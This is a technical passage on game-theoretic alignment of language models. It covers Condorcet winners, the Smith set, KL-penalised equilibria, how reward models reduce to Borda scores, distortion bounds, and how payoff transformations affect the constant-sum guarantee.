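A cycle doesn't always make the equilibrium policy mix its answers. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, where the first three form a cycle but $y_4$ beats $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. Always answering $y_4$ is an equilibrium, because no response wins more than half the time against it.

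A response like $y_4$, which a majority prefers to each of the others, is a *Condorcet winner*. Liu and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium in which the policy always gives the same response if and only if a Condorcet winner exists. That equilibrium is unique, and the response is the Condorcet winner. If there is no Condorcet winner, every equilibrium policy randomizes over two or more responses.

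The theorem relies on a *no-tie assumption*, which is that $P(y \succ y') \neq \tfrac12$ for any two different responses. This holds if an odd number of annotators each rank all the responses strictly. Without it, two responses could tie with each other and beat all the others. Always giving either one would then be an equilibrium, although neither would be a Condorcet winner.

If always answering $y^*$ is an equilibrium, then $y^*$ wins at least half the time against every other response. Since we assume there are no ties, it wins more than half the time, so it is a Condorcet winner. Conversely, nothing scores above one half against a Condorcet winner, so always giving it is an equilibrium. This equilibrium is unique. Suppose some equilibrium policy $\pi$ sometimes gives a different response. Then $y^*$ scores one half when $\pi$ answers $y^*$ and more than one half otherwise, so its overall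 score against $\pi$ is more than one half, which is impossible against an equilibrium policy.

### The Smith set

Liu and colleagues also describe which responses can appear in the mixture. They prove that, without ties, the responses divide in exactly one way into ordered tiers, so that every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one. Each tier is either a single response or a group whose members can all be arranged in a cycle, each beating the next. An equilibrium policy uses only responses from the top tier.

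Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, equate the top tier with the *Smith set* from voting theory, the smallest non-empty set of responses that each beat every response outside the set. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that response.

To prove the result, suppose an equilibrium policy sometimes gives responses from outside the Smith set. A rival policy could answer only from the set, keeping the original's relative probabilities for its members. When the original answers from inside the set, both policies draw from the same distribution, so they tie on average. When it answers from outside, the rival wins more than half the time. The rival therefore scores above one half overall, which is impossible against an equilibrium policy. If the original never answers from inside the set, a rival that always gives any one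 member of the set beats it.

The Smith set can't have exactly two members, because one would beat the other and be a Condorcet winner. If it has three, the equilibrium is unique and uses all of them. If it has four or more, some may go unused. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, four responses form a cycle, but the only equilibrium gives three of them a probability of one third each and never uses the fourth. The fourth response beats one of the three with probability 2/3 and loses to each of the other two with the same probability, so it beats the mixture with a probability of only 4/9.

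### How often there is a Condorcet winner

Liu and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is normally mixed. They model each annotator's ranking as a random draw and keep the number of annotators fixed. As the number of responses $n$ grows, the probability that the majority preferences contain a cycle approaches one exponentially fast. The probability of a Condorcet winner goes to zero, and with three annotators it falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. They conclude that preference games can preserve minority preferences without any term in the objective that rewards diversity.

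The conclusion depends heavily on the random model. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. In the more general version, each response has a weight, and an annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed bounds however many responses there are. If one response has ten times the weight of each of the other 999, an annotator still ranks it first only about 1 per cent of the time. Under this model, therefore, no single response is likely to be an annotator's favourite when there are many responses, which is hard to believe for a question with one correct answer.

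A cycle is more plausible among many near-identical texts. Ten phrasings of one correct answer could easily beat one another in a cycle, and the equilibrium policy would then mix over phrasings. That mixing doesn't help people who hold a minority view. The case for mixing is much stronger when real disagreement produces the cycle, as in the example of Munos and colleagues.

### How the KL penalty weakens the guarantee

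All of this applies to the game without a KL penalty, and Liu and colleagues state their results for the limit as the penalty's weight $\tau$ goes to zero. When $\tau$ is positive, the equilibrium policy assigns some probability to every response that the reference policy $\mu$ might give. It therefore mixes even when there is a Condorcet winner, and it can use responses outside the Smith set.

The one-half guarantee changes too. The equilibrium of the penalised game secures one half of the *penalised* payoff, so $P_\tau(\pi^* \succ \pi) \ge P_\tau(\pi^* \succ \pi^*) = \tfrac12$. Munos and colleagues use this inequality in their convergence proof. Writing out $P_\tau(\pi^* \succ \pi)$ and moving its two penalty terms to the right-hand side gives the floor on the actual win rate:

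$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \mu) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \mu)$$

The policy $\pi^*$ is still guaranteed to win at least half the time against any rival that is at least as close to the reference policy $\mu$ as $\pi^*$ is. Against $\mu$ itself, whose divergence is zero, $\pi^*$ wins at least $\tfrac12 + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \mu)$ of the time, so training has improved the policy by the judge's standards. The guaranteed win rate drops below one half against a rival further from $\mu$ than $\pi^*$ is, which is why Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues don't count the penalised equilibrium as robustly aligned.

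In the cycle from the previous section, each response beats the next with probability 2/3. The reference policy gave the three responses probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 per cent, and the equilibrium with $\tau = 0.1$ gave them 47.5, 17.3 and 35.2 per cent. A rival that always answers $y_3$ beats this equilibrium policy 55 per cent of the time, so the policy's duality gap in the original game is 0.10, although the gap computed from the penalised payoffs is zero.

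The floor in this case is only 34.5 per cent, well below the 45 per cent that the policy actually achieves. The equilibrium condition from the previous section explains the difference. Averaging that condition over $\pi$ and over $\pi^*$ and subtracting gives an exact formula:

$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) = \tfrac12 + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \mu) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$$

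The inequality leaves out the last term, which is never negative and is large for a rival that behaves very differently from $\pi^*$.

The floor can be useless for long texts. With the $\tau = 0.008$ that Munos and colleagues chose, it reaches zero once the rival's divergence exceeds the equilibrium policy's by 62.5. If a rival always gives one fixed answer of 80 tokens, and the reference policy gives each of those tokens a probability of one third, the rival's divergence is $80 \ln 3$, or about 88. The equilibrium policy may still do well against this rival, but the floor is above zero only if the equilibrium policy's own divergence is above about 25.

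### A guarantee relative to the judge

The payoffs come from a preference model, so an equilibrium policy is hard to beat according to that model's estimates. How well this result reflects people's preferences depends on the errors in those estimates.

Some errors by the judge are harmless. Shi and colleagues prove that if there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always gives that response, as long as the judge favors the better response in every comparison and scores a response against itself at one half. In this case, reporting 0.9 where the true figure is 0.6 doesn't change the policy. Without a Condorcet winner, the exact figures matter because they set the proportions of the mixture.

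Getting every majority right is hard when margins are slim. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem of *fragile consensus*, in which a policy may concentrate on responses whose advantage is too small to tell apart from noise, and a slight change in the preferences can reverse which response comes out on top. In the four-response example, suppose the judge estimates that $y_4$ beats $y_3$ with probability 0.51, but the true figure is 0.49. There is then no longer a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium changes from always answering $y_4$ to answering $y_3$ half the time and $y_2$ and $y_4$ a quarter of the time each.

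Here, a small change in the preferences changes the equilibrium policy but only slightly weakens the guarantee. A model that always answers $y_4$ now loses to $y_3$, but only 51 per cent of the time. In general, if the judge's error is at most $\delta$ on every pair of responses, every win rate is off by at most $\delta$, so the judge's equilibrium policy wins at least $\tfrac12 - \delta$ of the time under the true preferences.

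Large errors on a few responses do more harm. Suppose the judge prefers a flattering but empty response to everything else with probability 0.9, while people prefer it with probability 0.2. The equilibrium policy will always give that response and win at least half the time according to the judge, but people will choose the alternative 80 per cent of the time. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* therefore measures the duality gap under the true preferences, even though its method can use only an imperfect judge. How hard the task is then depends partly on how well samples from the reference policy cover the responses that other policies might give.

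Ahmed and colleagues build the uncertainty into the game. The opponent chooses both a rival policy and a set of preferences $p$, which can be anything in a region $\mathcal{P}$ around the judge's estimates:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\pi'} \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; P_p(\pi \succ \pi')$$

They limit the region by capping the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences between the new and the estimated probability for every pair. Moving one comparison from 0.51 to 0.49 adds only 0.0008 to this sum, while moving one from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 0.087, so slim majorities are the easiest to overturn. If the true preferences lie in the region, the value of the new game, ignoring the KL penalty, is a lower bound on the policy's true win rate. This bound can't exceed one half, because the rival can still copy the policy, and it is usually lower. The developer accepts a weaker guarantee that holds for more possible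 judges.

Solving this problem exactly is computationally hard in general, so Ahmed and colleagues optimise an easier lower bound. In a summarisation task, outside language-model judges preferred the resulting policy to one trained with Munos and colleagues' algorithm in five of six configurations. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments can't confirm the guarantee. The guarantee also depends on a radius that the developer has to choose, and if the judge has a large blind spot, the true preferences may lie outside the region.

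### What the win rate averages over

The win rate $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is an average over prompts, but an exact equilibrium policy without a KL penalty wins at least half the time against any rival on every prompt that can occur, provided that it can choose its answers to each prompt freely. If it lost to some response more than half the time on one such prompt, a rival could give that response there, copy the policy on every other prompt, and win more than half the time overall, so the policy would not be an equilibrium.

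A trained model is only close to equilibrium, and its average duality gap doesn't show how its weaknesses are spread across prompts. An average gap of 0.02 might mean that the strongest rival wins 51 per cent of the time on every prompt, or that the model is unbeatable on 98 per cent of prompts and that on the other 2 per cent there is an answer everyone prefers to its own. The small average is little reassurance if those 2 per cent are medical emergencies. The guarantee also doesn't cover prompts that never occur in the training distribution.

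The win rate also averages over people, so a policy can satisfy the one-half guarantee and still give a large minority its least favourite answer every time. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, three of five people rank blue first, then red, then green, and the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Blue is the Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy always answers blue, which two people like least. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this the right outcome because they think a majority should get its way.

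A win rate compares answers only with one another. If every response the model can produce to a legal question cites an invented case, the equilibrium policy picks the most persuasive one and still wins at least half the time against any rival limited to the same responses. The value of the game is one half whether the answers are excellent or useless, so a developer who wants to know if they are good enough has to check them against an outside standard, such as whether the cited cases exist.

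## How does the equilibrium differ from the optimum of a learned reward model?

Maximising a learned reward is a special case of playing a zero-sum game. Suppose a reward model gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$, and each player's payoff is its own score minus the opponent's. If the first player responds with $y$ and the second with $y'$, their payoffs are $r(y) - r(y')$ and $r(y') - r(y)$, which add up to zero. The first player can't influence $r(y')$, so its best choice is the highest-scoring response, whatever the opponent does.

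If the payoff is a sum of one term for each player's response, the equilibrium and the reward model's optimum still coincide under a KL penalty. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) points out that the penalised equilibrium is then the RLHF policy, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$.

In the preference game, the payoff is a win probability instead of a score difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model this probability is $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, which flattens as the score difference grows, so the payoff no longer splits into separate terms for $y$ and $y'$. When the score difference $d$ is small, it nearly does, since $\sigma(d) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{d}{4}$. The preference game then behaves like RLHF with a penalty four times as strong, which is why the same $\tau$ kept the policy closer to the reference in the earlier example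 with two responses.

Without a penalty, the shape of the curve doesn't matter. If the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences exactly and no two responses tie, the response with the highest score beats every other response more than half the time, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that RLHF and the preference game then both end with a policy that always gives this response.

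### Constraints can separate the two

Munos and colleagues show that the two methods can disagree even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. In their example, three responses $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ have scores 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$. So $y_2$ beats $y_1$ with probability 9/10 and beats $y_3$ with probability 9/11, while $y_3$ beats $y_1$ with probability 2/3.

Now suppose the policy has to give $y_1$ exactly twice the probability of $y_2$. It can always answer $y_3$, or mix $y_1$ and $y_2$ in the ratio two to one, or do something in between. The mixture's average score is $\tfrac13 \log 9 \approx 0.73$, which is higher than the 0.69 for $y_3$, so reward maximisation leads to the mixture. But $y_3$ beats the mixture with probability

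$$\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac{2}{11} = \tfrac{50}{99} \approx 0.505$$

and the preference game leads to $y_3$. The large lead of $y_2$ raises the mixture's average score by its full amount, whereas a win counts once however large the lead.

The constraint is artificial, though Munos and colleagues note that a strong KL penalty on part of the decision can have nearly the same effect. An ordinary KL penalty has a much smaller effect here. If the reference policy gives each of the three responses equal probability and $\tau = 1$, RLHF gives them 8, 75 and 17 per cent and the preference game gives them 27, 42 and 31 per cent. Most of this gap comes from the scale of the penalty, since RLHF with $\tau = 4$ gives 26, 44 and 30 per cent. Developers tune that scale separately for each method anyway. If preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, there would be little reason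 to train a model with the game.

### What a reward model learns when it can't fit the data

The combined preferences of a group rarely fit the Bradley-Terry model. Even if each person's choices follow the model with their own scores, averaging their choice probabilities generally gives values that no single set of scores can reproduce under the model. Fitting a reward model therefore requires a compromise between comparisons, which a theorem describes.

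Fix a prompt, and let $\rho$ be the distribution from which the data collectors draw both responses in each comparison. Assume that they have unlimited data and that every response can have its own score. The Borda score of a response is its average win rate against the data:

$$B(y) = \sum_{z} \rho(z)\, P(y \succ z)$$

The theorem, as Halpern and colleagues state it, is that the fitted reward ranks responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores. The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score $r(y)$ is zero, which gives

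$$\sum_z \rho(z)\, \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) \;=\; \sum_z \rho(z)\, P(y \succ z) \;=\; B(y)$$

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Under this equation, the fitted model matches each response's average win rate but may get every individual comparison wrong.

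A learned reward model and the equilibrium condition both score a response by its average win rate, but against different opponents. The reward model uses $P(y \succ \rho)$, the win rate against the comparison data, which stays fixed while the policy trains. The equilibrium condition uses $P(y \succ \pi^*)$, the win rate against the trained policy itself.

In practice, a reward model uses one network to score every response, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that, when rewards are linear in fixed features of the text, the fitted reward can rank two responses in the wrong order even if every annotator prefers the same one. A preference model also shares its parameters across comparisons, so it isn't obviously immune to this kind of error.

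### An example where the choices differ

Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.55, A to C with probability 0.55, and B to C with probability 0.95. Each response appears equally often in the comparison data.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.533 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.633 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.333 |

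Response A is the Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy without a penalty always answers A. The reward model ranks B first because B beats C so often. Its fitted scores are about 0.44 for B, 0 for A and −0.89 for C, which imply that B beats A with probability 0.61, but the true probability is 0.45. Its probabilities for the other two comparisons are also off by 0.16.

If the data collectors drop C, only the comparison between A and B remains, and the reward model ranks A first, even though preferences between A and B have not changed. More generally, B's Borda score exceeds A's by $0.45\,\rho(C) - 0.05$, so the reward model ranks B first whenever C makes up more than one ninth of the data.

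B may be a reasonable choice. If each person has a consistent ranking, between 40 and 45 per cent of people must rank A last. For example, the figures fit a population in which 50 per cent rank the responses A, B, C, 5 per cent rank them A, C, B, and 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. Only 5 per cent of this population rank B last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda favours broadly acceptable responses, but they also give the standard complaint that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones.

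The argument for A is that a majority prefers it to either alternative, and that a response almost nobody prefers to B shouldn't affect the choice between A and B. But which answer serves people better depends on how strongly they feel, which the comparisons don't measure. Two populations can produce the same table even though B is better on average for one and A for the other. In the first, the people who prefer A value it at 1 and B at 0.9, while the others value B at 1 and A at 0, so B averages 0.945 and A 0.55. In the second, everyone values B at 0.1, while the people who prefer A value it at 1 and the others value it at 0, so A averages 0.55 and B 0.1.

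The earlier example with blue, red and green has the same structure. Blue is the Condorcet winner, but red has the higher Borda score. Liu and colleagues use the same rankings to show that RLHF can miss a Condorcet winner.

The disagreement can disappear if developers reduce the labels for each pair to a majority verdict before they fit the reward model, as many do. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. A beats both of the others, so the reward model would also rank A first.

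The KL penalty can also make B more likely than A at equilibrium. B has a higher win rate than A against any opponent that answers C more than one ninth of the time, and a strong penalty keeps C in the equilibrium policy. With a uniform reference policy and $\tau = 0.5$, the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C are about 36, 41 and 23 per cent. With $\tau = 0.05$, they are about 69, 30 and 2 per cent. B is more likely than A when $\tau$ is above about 0.18.

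### Dependence on the comparison data

Munos and colleagues prove that a reward model's dependence on $\rho$ is unavoidable if the best Bradley-Terry fit gets some comparison wrong. In that case, another distribution over the same responses leads to different scores. They prove this by making one of the two responses in that comparison more common in the data. The fit has to match each response's average win rate under the new distribution, and the old scores no longer do.

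An ideal preference model doesn't have this problem, because it estimates each pair's probability separately. Collecting more comparisons of A and C makes the estimate for that pair more precise but doesn't change the estimate for A and B. Munos and colleagues claim this only for unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. A real preference model is less accurate on responses that are rare in its training data, so it also depends on the distribution, though they expect it to do so much less than a reward model does.

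This matters most when developers collect data in several rounds. Suppose the first reward model gives B the highest reward, and the policy trained on it almost never answers C. If the next round of comparisons uses that policy's responses, the share of C falls below one ninth and the new reward model gives A the highest reward. Developers can train a preference model on the old and new comparisons together.

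Public rankings of language models have the same weakness. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, observe that Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. A language model's rank therefore depends partly on which opponents the site gives it.

### Exact and near duplicates

Language models produce many versions of the same answer, so some answers appear in the data far more often than others. Suppose A, B and C start out equally common, as before, and C is then replaced by ten wordings that people judge identical, each as common as A or B. C's share of the data rises from one third to ten twelfths, and B's advantage over A in Borda score grows from 0.10 to 0.325, even though the number of paraphrases is no evidence of what people want.

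Without a penalty, adding exact copies of a response does not change the total probability the equilibrium assigns to it. The equilibrium may split that probability between the copies, as with the earlier pair of responses that differ only by a space.

Near duplicates are harder to handle, because Halpern and colleagues warn that they can change a maximal lottery however close the copies are. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.501, so the equilibrium policy always answers A. Now add A′, a rewording of A that beats A with probability 0.501 but loses to B with the same probability. The three responses form a cycle with equal margins, so the equilibrium gives each of them one third. B's probability has risen from zero even though hardly anyone can tell A′ from A. This happens only when the majorities are as slim as the difference between the copies, and ignoring it does little harm, since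 a policy that keeps answering A still wins 49.9 per cent of the time against A′.

Reward models can be made less sensitive to added paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a method by Procaccia and colleagues that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Responses in a crowded region get small weights, so adding another paraphrase changes the scores only slightly. The method still requires choosing how to measure the distance between two texts. The weights also don't remove C's influence. If A, B and C represent regions of equal size, C's weight is one third, and the reward model still ranks B first.

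### How often preferences fit a reward

A reward function could be adequate without matching any probabilities, as long as it gave the higher score to whichever response in a pair a majority prefers. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, such a function exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. When there is no cycle, the majority preferences put the responses in a single order that the scores can follow, whereas a cycle would require each response in it to score higher than itself.

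The example with A, B and C has no cycle, and scores of 3, 2 and 1 agree with every majority preference. The Bradley-Terry fit still ranks B first. The absence of cycles therefore guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but not that standard training will find it.

Liu and colleagues find that a cycle becomes almost certain when annotators rank many responses at random. For example, with three annotators and all rankings equally likely, any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. Three hundred responses can be split into a hundred separate groups of three, and the probability that none of these groups forms a cycle is $(17/18)^{100}$, or about 0.3 per cent.

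The result assumes that no response is far more popular than the rest, so it doesn't show that real preferences almost never fit a reward. If nearly everyone agrees that correct answers beat incorrect ones, cycles will mostly occur among answers of similar quality. A reward function then can't represent the preferences exactly, but the error may do very little harm. Finding out how much harm it can do requires a measure other than the number of majorities the reward gets wrong.

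### How much value each method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss in terms of *utility*, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a person values a response. Person $i$ chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y) - u_i(y'))\big)$, so each individual follows a Bradley-Terry model with personal utilities. The number $\eta$ determines how reliably choices follow utilities. Someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time when $\eta = 1$ and 99.3 per cent of the time when $\eta = 5$. (Gölz and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\eta$.)

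Let $W(\pi)$ be the average utility that people get from a policy. The *distortion* of a method is the worst-case ratio

$$\frac{\max_{\pi} W(\pi)}{W(\pi_{\mathrm{learned}})}$$

over all populations, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

No method can avoid some distortion if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose $\eta = 5$ and 19.9 per cent of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. When the special response is compared with any other, the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, and each response wins half the time. Every comparison in the data then has even odds, so no method can tell which response is special. The special response has an average utility of 0.199, against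 0.080 for each of the others. With many responses to choose from, any method will usually miss it and get an average utility about 2.5 times lower.

The equilibrium policy never does worse than the best possible guarantee:

$$\frac{W(\pi_{\mathrm{best}})}{W(\pi^*)} \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

The right-hand side is 1.08 for $\eta = 1$, 2.53 for $\eta = 5$ and 5.00 for $\eta = 10$. The proof needs one inequality about the logistic function. For utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

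$$\sigma\big(\eta(u - v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\Big(\frac{u}{4} - \ell\, v\Big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12}{\eta}$$

This holds because the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero for positive leads, and above the straight line from zero to its value at a lead of 1. Averaging over people and responses turns the left side into a win rate and the right side into average utilities. Since $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against every rival, it does so against the policy with the highest average utility, and therefore

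$$0 \;\le\; P(\pi^* \succ \pi_{\mathrm{best}}) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\Big(\tfrac14 W(\pi^*) - \ell\, W(\pi_{\mathrm{best}})\Big)$$

Rearranging gives the bound. RLHF compares both its choice and the best policy with the data distribution rather than directly with each other, so the same argument requires applying the inequality twice. This gives the square of the factor, which is 6.4 for $\eta = 5$. The table shows how the worst case grows for large $\eta$.

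| | No limit on the policy | Policy must stay close to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about $\eta/2$ | at least about $\eta/2$ |
| Preference game | about $\eta/2$ | about $\eta/2$ |
| RLHF | between about $\eta$ and order $\eta^2$ | can grow exponentially in $\eta$ |

The exponential case comes from a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. Let $\eta = 10$. One person in 5,000 values response $b$ at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0. Almost all comparisons involve $c$, which nearly always wins. But $b$ beats $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does, because the few people who like $b$ almost always choose it over $c$. The reward model therefore scores $b$ above $a$. If the reference policy almost never answers $c$ and the trained policy has to stay close to it, the choice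 is effectively between $a$ and $b$. RLHF moves towards $b$, which has an average utility of 0.0002, when $a$ would have given about 0.1. RLHF can therefore lose a factor of about 500 here, whereas the equilibrium can lose at most a factor of 5.

This happens only if $c$ appears in the data tens of thousands of times as often as $a$ or $b$. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do this badly when the comparisons use responses from the reference policy itself, which is closer to ordinary practice. They know only that the distortion can reach about $\eta$ in that case. They prove the bounds for a hard cap on the KL divergence. The guarantee for the game also holds with the usual KL penalty if the benchmark is the best policy that is no further from the reference than the trained policy is.

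The worst-case bound is also loose for questions on which people mostly agree. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove a sharper bound based on how much people lose by all getting the same policy instead of their own favourite responses. Suppose $\eta = 5$, the best single policy gives an average utility of 0.90, and giving each person their favourite responses would raise it to 0.92. The sharper bound then guarantees that the equilibrium policy gives at least 0.87, while the general bound guarantees only 0.36.

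Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion directly, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities. They simulated one comparison per person that always followed the ratings. The theoretical bound is infinite in this case. The equilibrium policy raised average utility across the whole population compared with choosing a coffee at random, but lowered it for several subgroups. In the worst-off group, its distortion was 1.28, compared with 1.12 for the random choice. A policy that could respond to people's group memberships reduced this to 1.08. The bound of Gölz and colleagues applies to the population average and does not guarantee anything for a particular group.

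### Is a worst-case opponent too pessimistic?

Koriyama and Liang object that the preference game assumes an adversary that a deployed model may never meet, and they doubt that such a pessimistic objective is always right for fine-tuning. In the example with A, B and C, always answering B wins 63 per cent of the time against a reference policy that chooses uniformly among the three, while always answering A wins only 53 per cent. The equilibrium is still to answer A, because B loses to A 55 per cent of the time. A developer who only wants to improve on the current model might reasonably prefer B.

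Their alternative replaces the opponent with a Markov chain, a random process in which each response depends only on the one before. Each step starts from a response $x$ and draws a new response $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{U(x,y)}$, where $U(x,y)$ is large if people prefer $y$ to $x$. The aligned policy is the distribution that the chain settles into.

Dropping the adversary also has drawbacks. With a uniform reference policy and $U(x,y) = (P(y \succ x) - \tfrac12)/0.05$, the chain settles at about 56 per cent A, 32 per cent B and 12 per cent C, while the game with $\tau = 0.05$ gives C less than 2 per cent. People prefer B to C 95 per cent of the time, but the chain moves from A to each of them equally often because B and C do equally well against A.

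The distortion bounds justify the equilibrium more generally. The developer wants a policy that wins at least half the time against the one with the highest average utility, but the comparisons don't reveal which policy that is. The equilibrium wins at least half the time against every rival, including that one, which is why Gölz and colleagues describe it as a hedge. No other method that gets one comparison from each person, including the Markov chain, can guarantee a better distortion ratio.

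This reply won't persuade everyone, because distortion is also a worst-case measure, taken over populations instead of opponents. Someone who finds it too pessimistic to focus on the worst opponent may object to distortion for the same reason. If most real populations are unlike the ones in the proofs, a reward model could serve people better on average despite its weaker guarantee.

The dispute matters less when the payoffs are closer to a sum of separate terms for the two responses. Koriyama and Liang measure this distance by the largest error of the best such sum. With payoffs of $P - \tfrac12$, the error is 0.15 in the example with A, B and C, where the largest payoff is 0.45. They prove that when the error is small, the game and the chain are both close to an RLHF policy whose reward is each response's average payoff against the reference policy, and that the leading correction to this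 policy is the same for both.

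## Which changes to the payoff keep the game constant-sum?

The guarantee that an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time depends on the preference game's rewards adding up to a constant and on both players having the same task. Researchers have proposed several changes to the game, for example to punish rare bad results or to allow for errors in the judge. Some changes preserve both features, while others remove one and weaken the guarantee.

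A game with four responses helps to compare them. Responses $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ form a cycle, in which each beats one of the other two with a majority of 90 per cent. Response $y_4$ loses narrowly to all three.

| | Against $y_1$ | Against $y_2$ | Against $y_3$ | Against $y_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| $y_2$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| $y_3$ | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
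| $y_4$ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

In the game without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ a probability of one third each. It gives $y_4$, which lies outside the Smith set, a probability of zero.

### Transforming the win probability

Shi and colleagues replace the payoff $P(y \succ y')$ with $\Psi(P(y \succ y'))$, where $\Psi$ can be any function of the win probability. The first player maximises the average of this payoff and the second minimises it. Assuming no ties, they find which functions preserve three properties of the original game. The conditions in the table are necessary and sufficient, though the last two rows also assume $\Psi$ is continuous at one half.

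| Property of the first player's equilibrium policy | Condition on $\Psi$ |
|---|---|
| Always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | $\Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t < \tfrac12$, and $\Psi(t) \ge \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t > \tfrac12$ |
| Also mixes its answers if there is none | $\Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t < \tfrac12$, and $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) \ge 2\Psi(\tfrac12)$ for all $t$ |
| Uses only responses from the Smith set | $\Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t < \tfrac12$, and $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12)$ for all $t$ |

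The equation for the Smith set is equivalent to the constant-sum condition when each player receives $\Psi$ of its own win probability. If one player wins with probability $t$, the two rewards add up to $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t)$, and the equation makes this total the same for every pair of responses. Shi and colleagues instead give the second player the negative of the first player's payoff, so their game is zero-sum for any $\Psi$. The equation makes their game symmetric once $\Psi(\tfrac12)$ is subtracted from the payoff.

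Either way, every policy scores exactly $\Psi(\tfrac12)$ against itself, so the earlier proof about the Smith set still works.

The log-odds function, $\Psi(t) = \log\frac{t}{1-t}$, keeps the game constant-sum because $\Psi(t)$ and $\Psi(1-t)$ always sum to zero. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, this payoff is the score difference from the previous section, so the game again amounts to maximising a reward. Unlike a reward model, the log-odds payoff can also represent cycles, but it gives more weight to lopsided win probabilities than the ordinary payoff does. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.6. The equilibrium policy answers C 67 per cent of the time under the ordinary payoff and 73 per cent of the time under the log-odds payoff. The log-odds policy gets average log-odds of at least zero against every rival, but it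 can still lose more than half the time, as it does against a rival that always answers B, which beats it 52 per cent of the time.

The square root, $\Psi(t) = \sqrt{t}$, satisfies only the condition for choosing a Condorcet winner. The sum $\sqrt{t} + \sqrt{1-t}$ is 1.41 for an even comparison and 1.26 for a split of 90 to 10, so the players' total payoff is lower when a comparison is lopsided. In the game with four responses, suppose the second player chooses among $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ at random. The first player then receives an average of 0.657 for answering $y_1$ and $\sqrt{0.45} \approx 0.671$ for answering $y_4$. Always answering $y_4$ is therefore an equilibrium strategy for the first player, although $y_4$ loses to every other response.

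Squaring the win probability has the opposite effect and rewards gambles. It satisfies the condition for mixing but not the one for the Smith set. If $y_4$ is replaced with three responses that form their own 90 per cent cycle and each lose to $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ 55 per cent of the time, the first player's equilibrium policy answers from this inferior group 26 per cent of the time, because the first player gains when both players answer from the same cycle.

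Some functions that jump at one half need not satisfy the equation. Shi and colleagues show that a payoff with three values, highest for any majority win, lower for a tie and lowest for a loss, always keeps the policy in the Smith set, whatever those values are.

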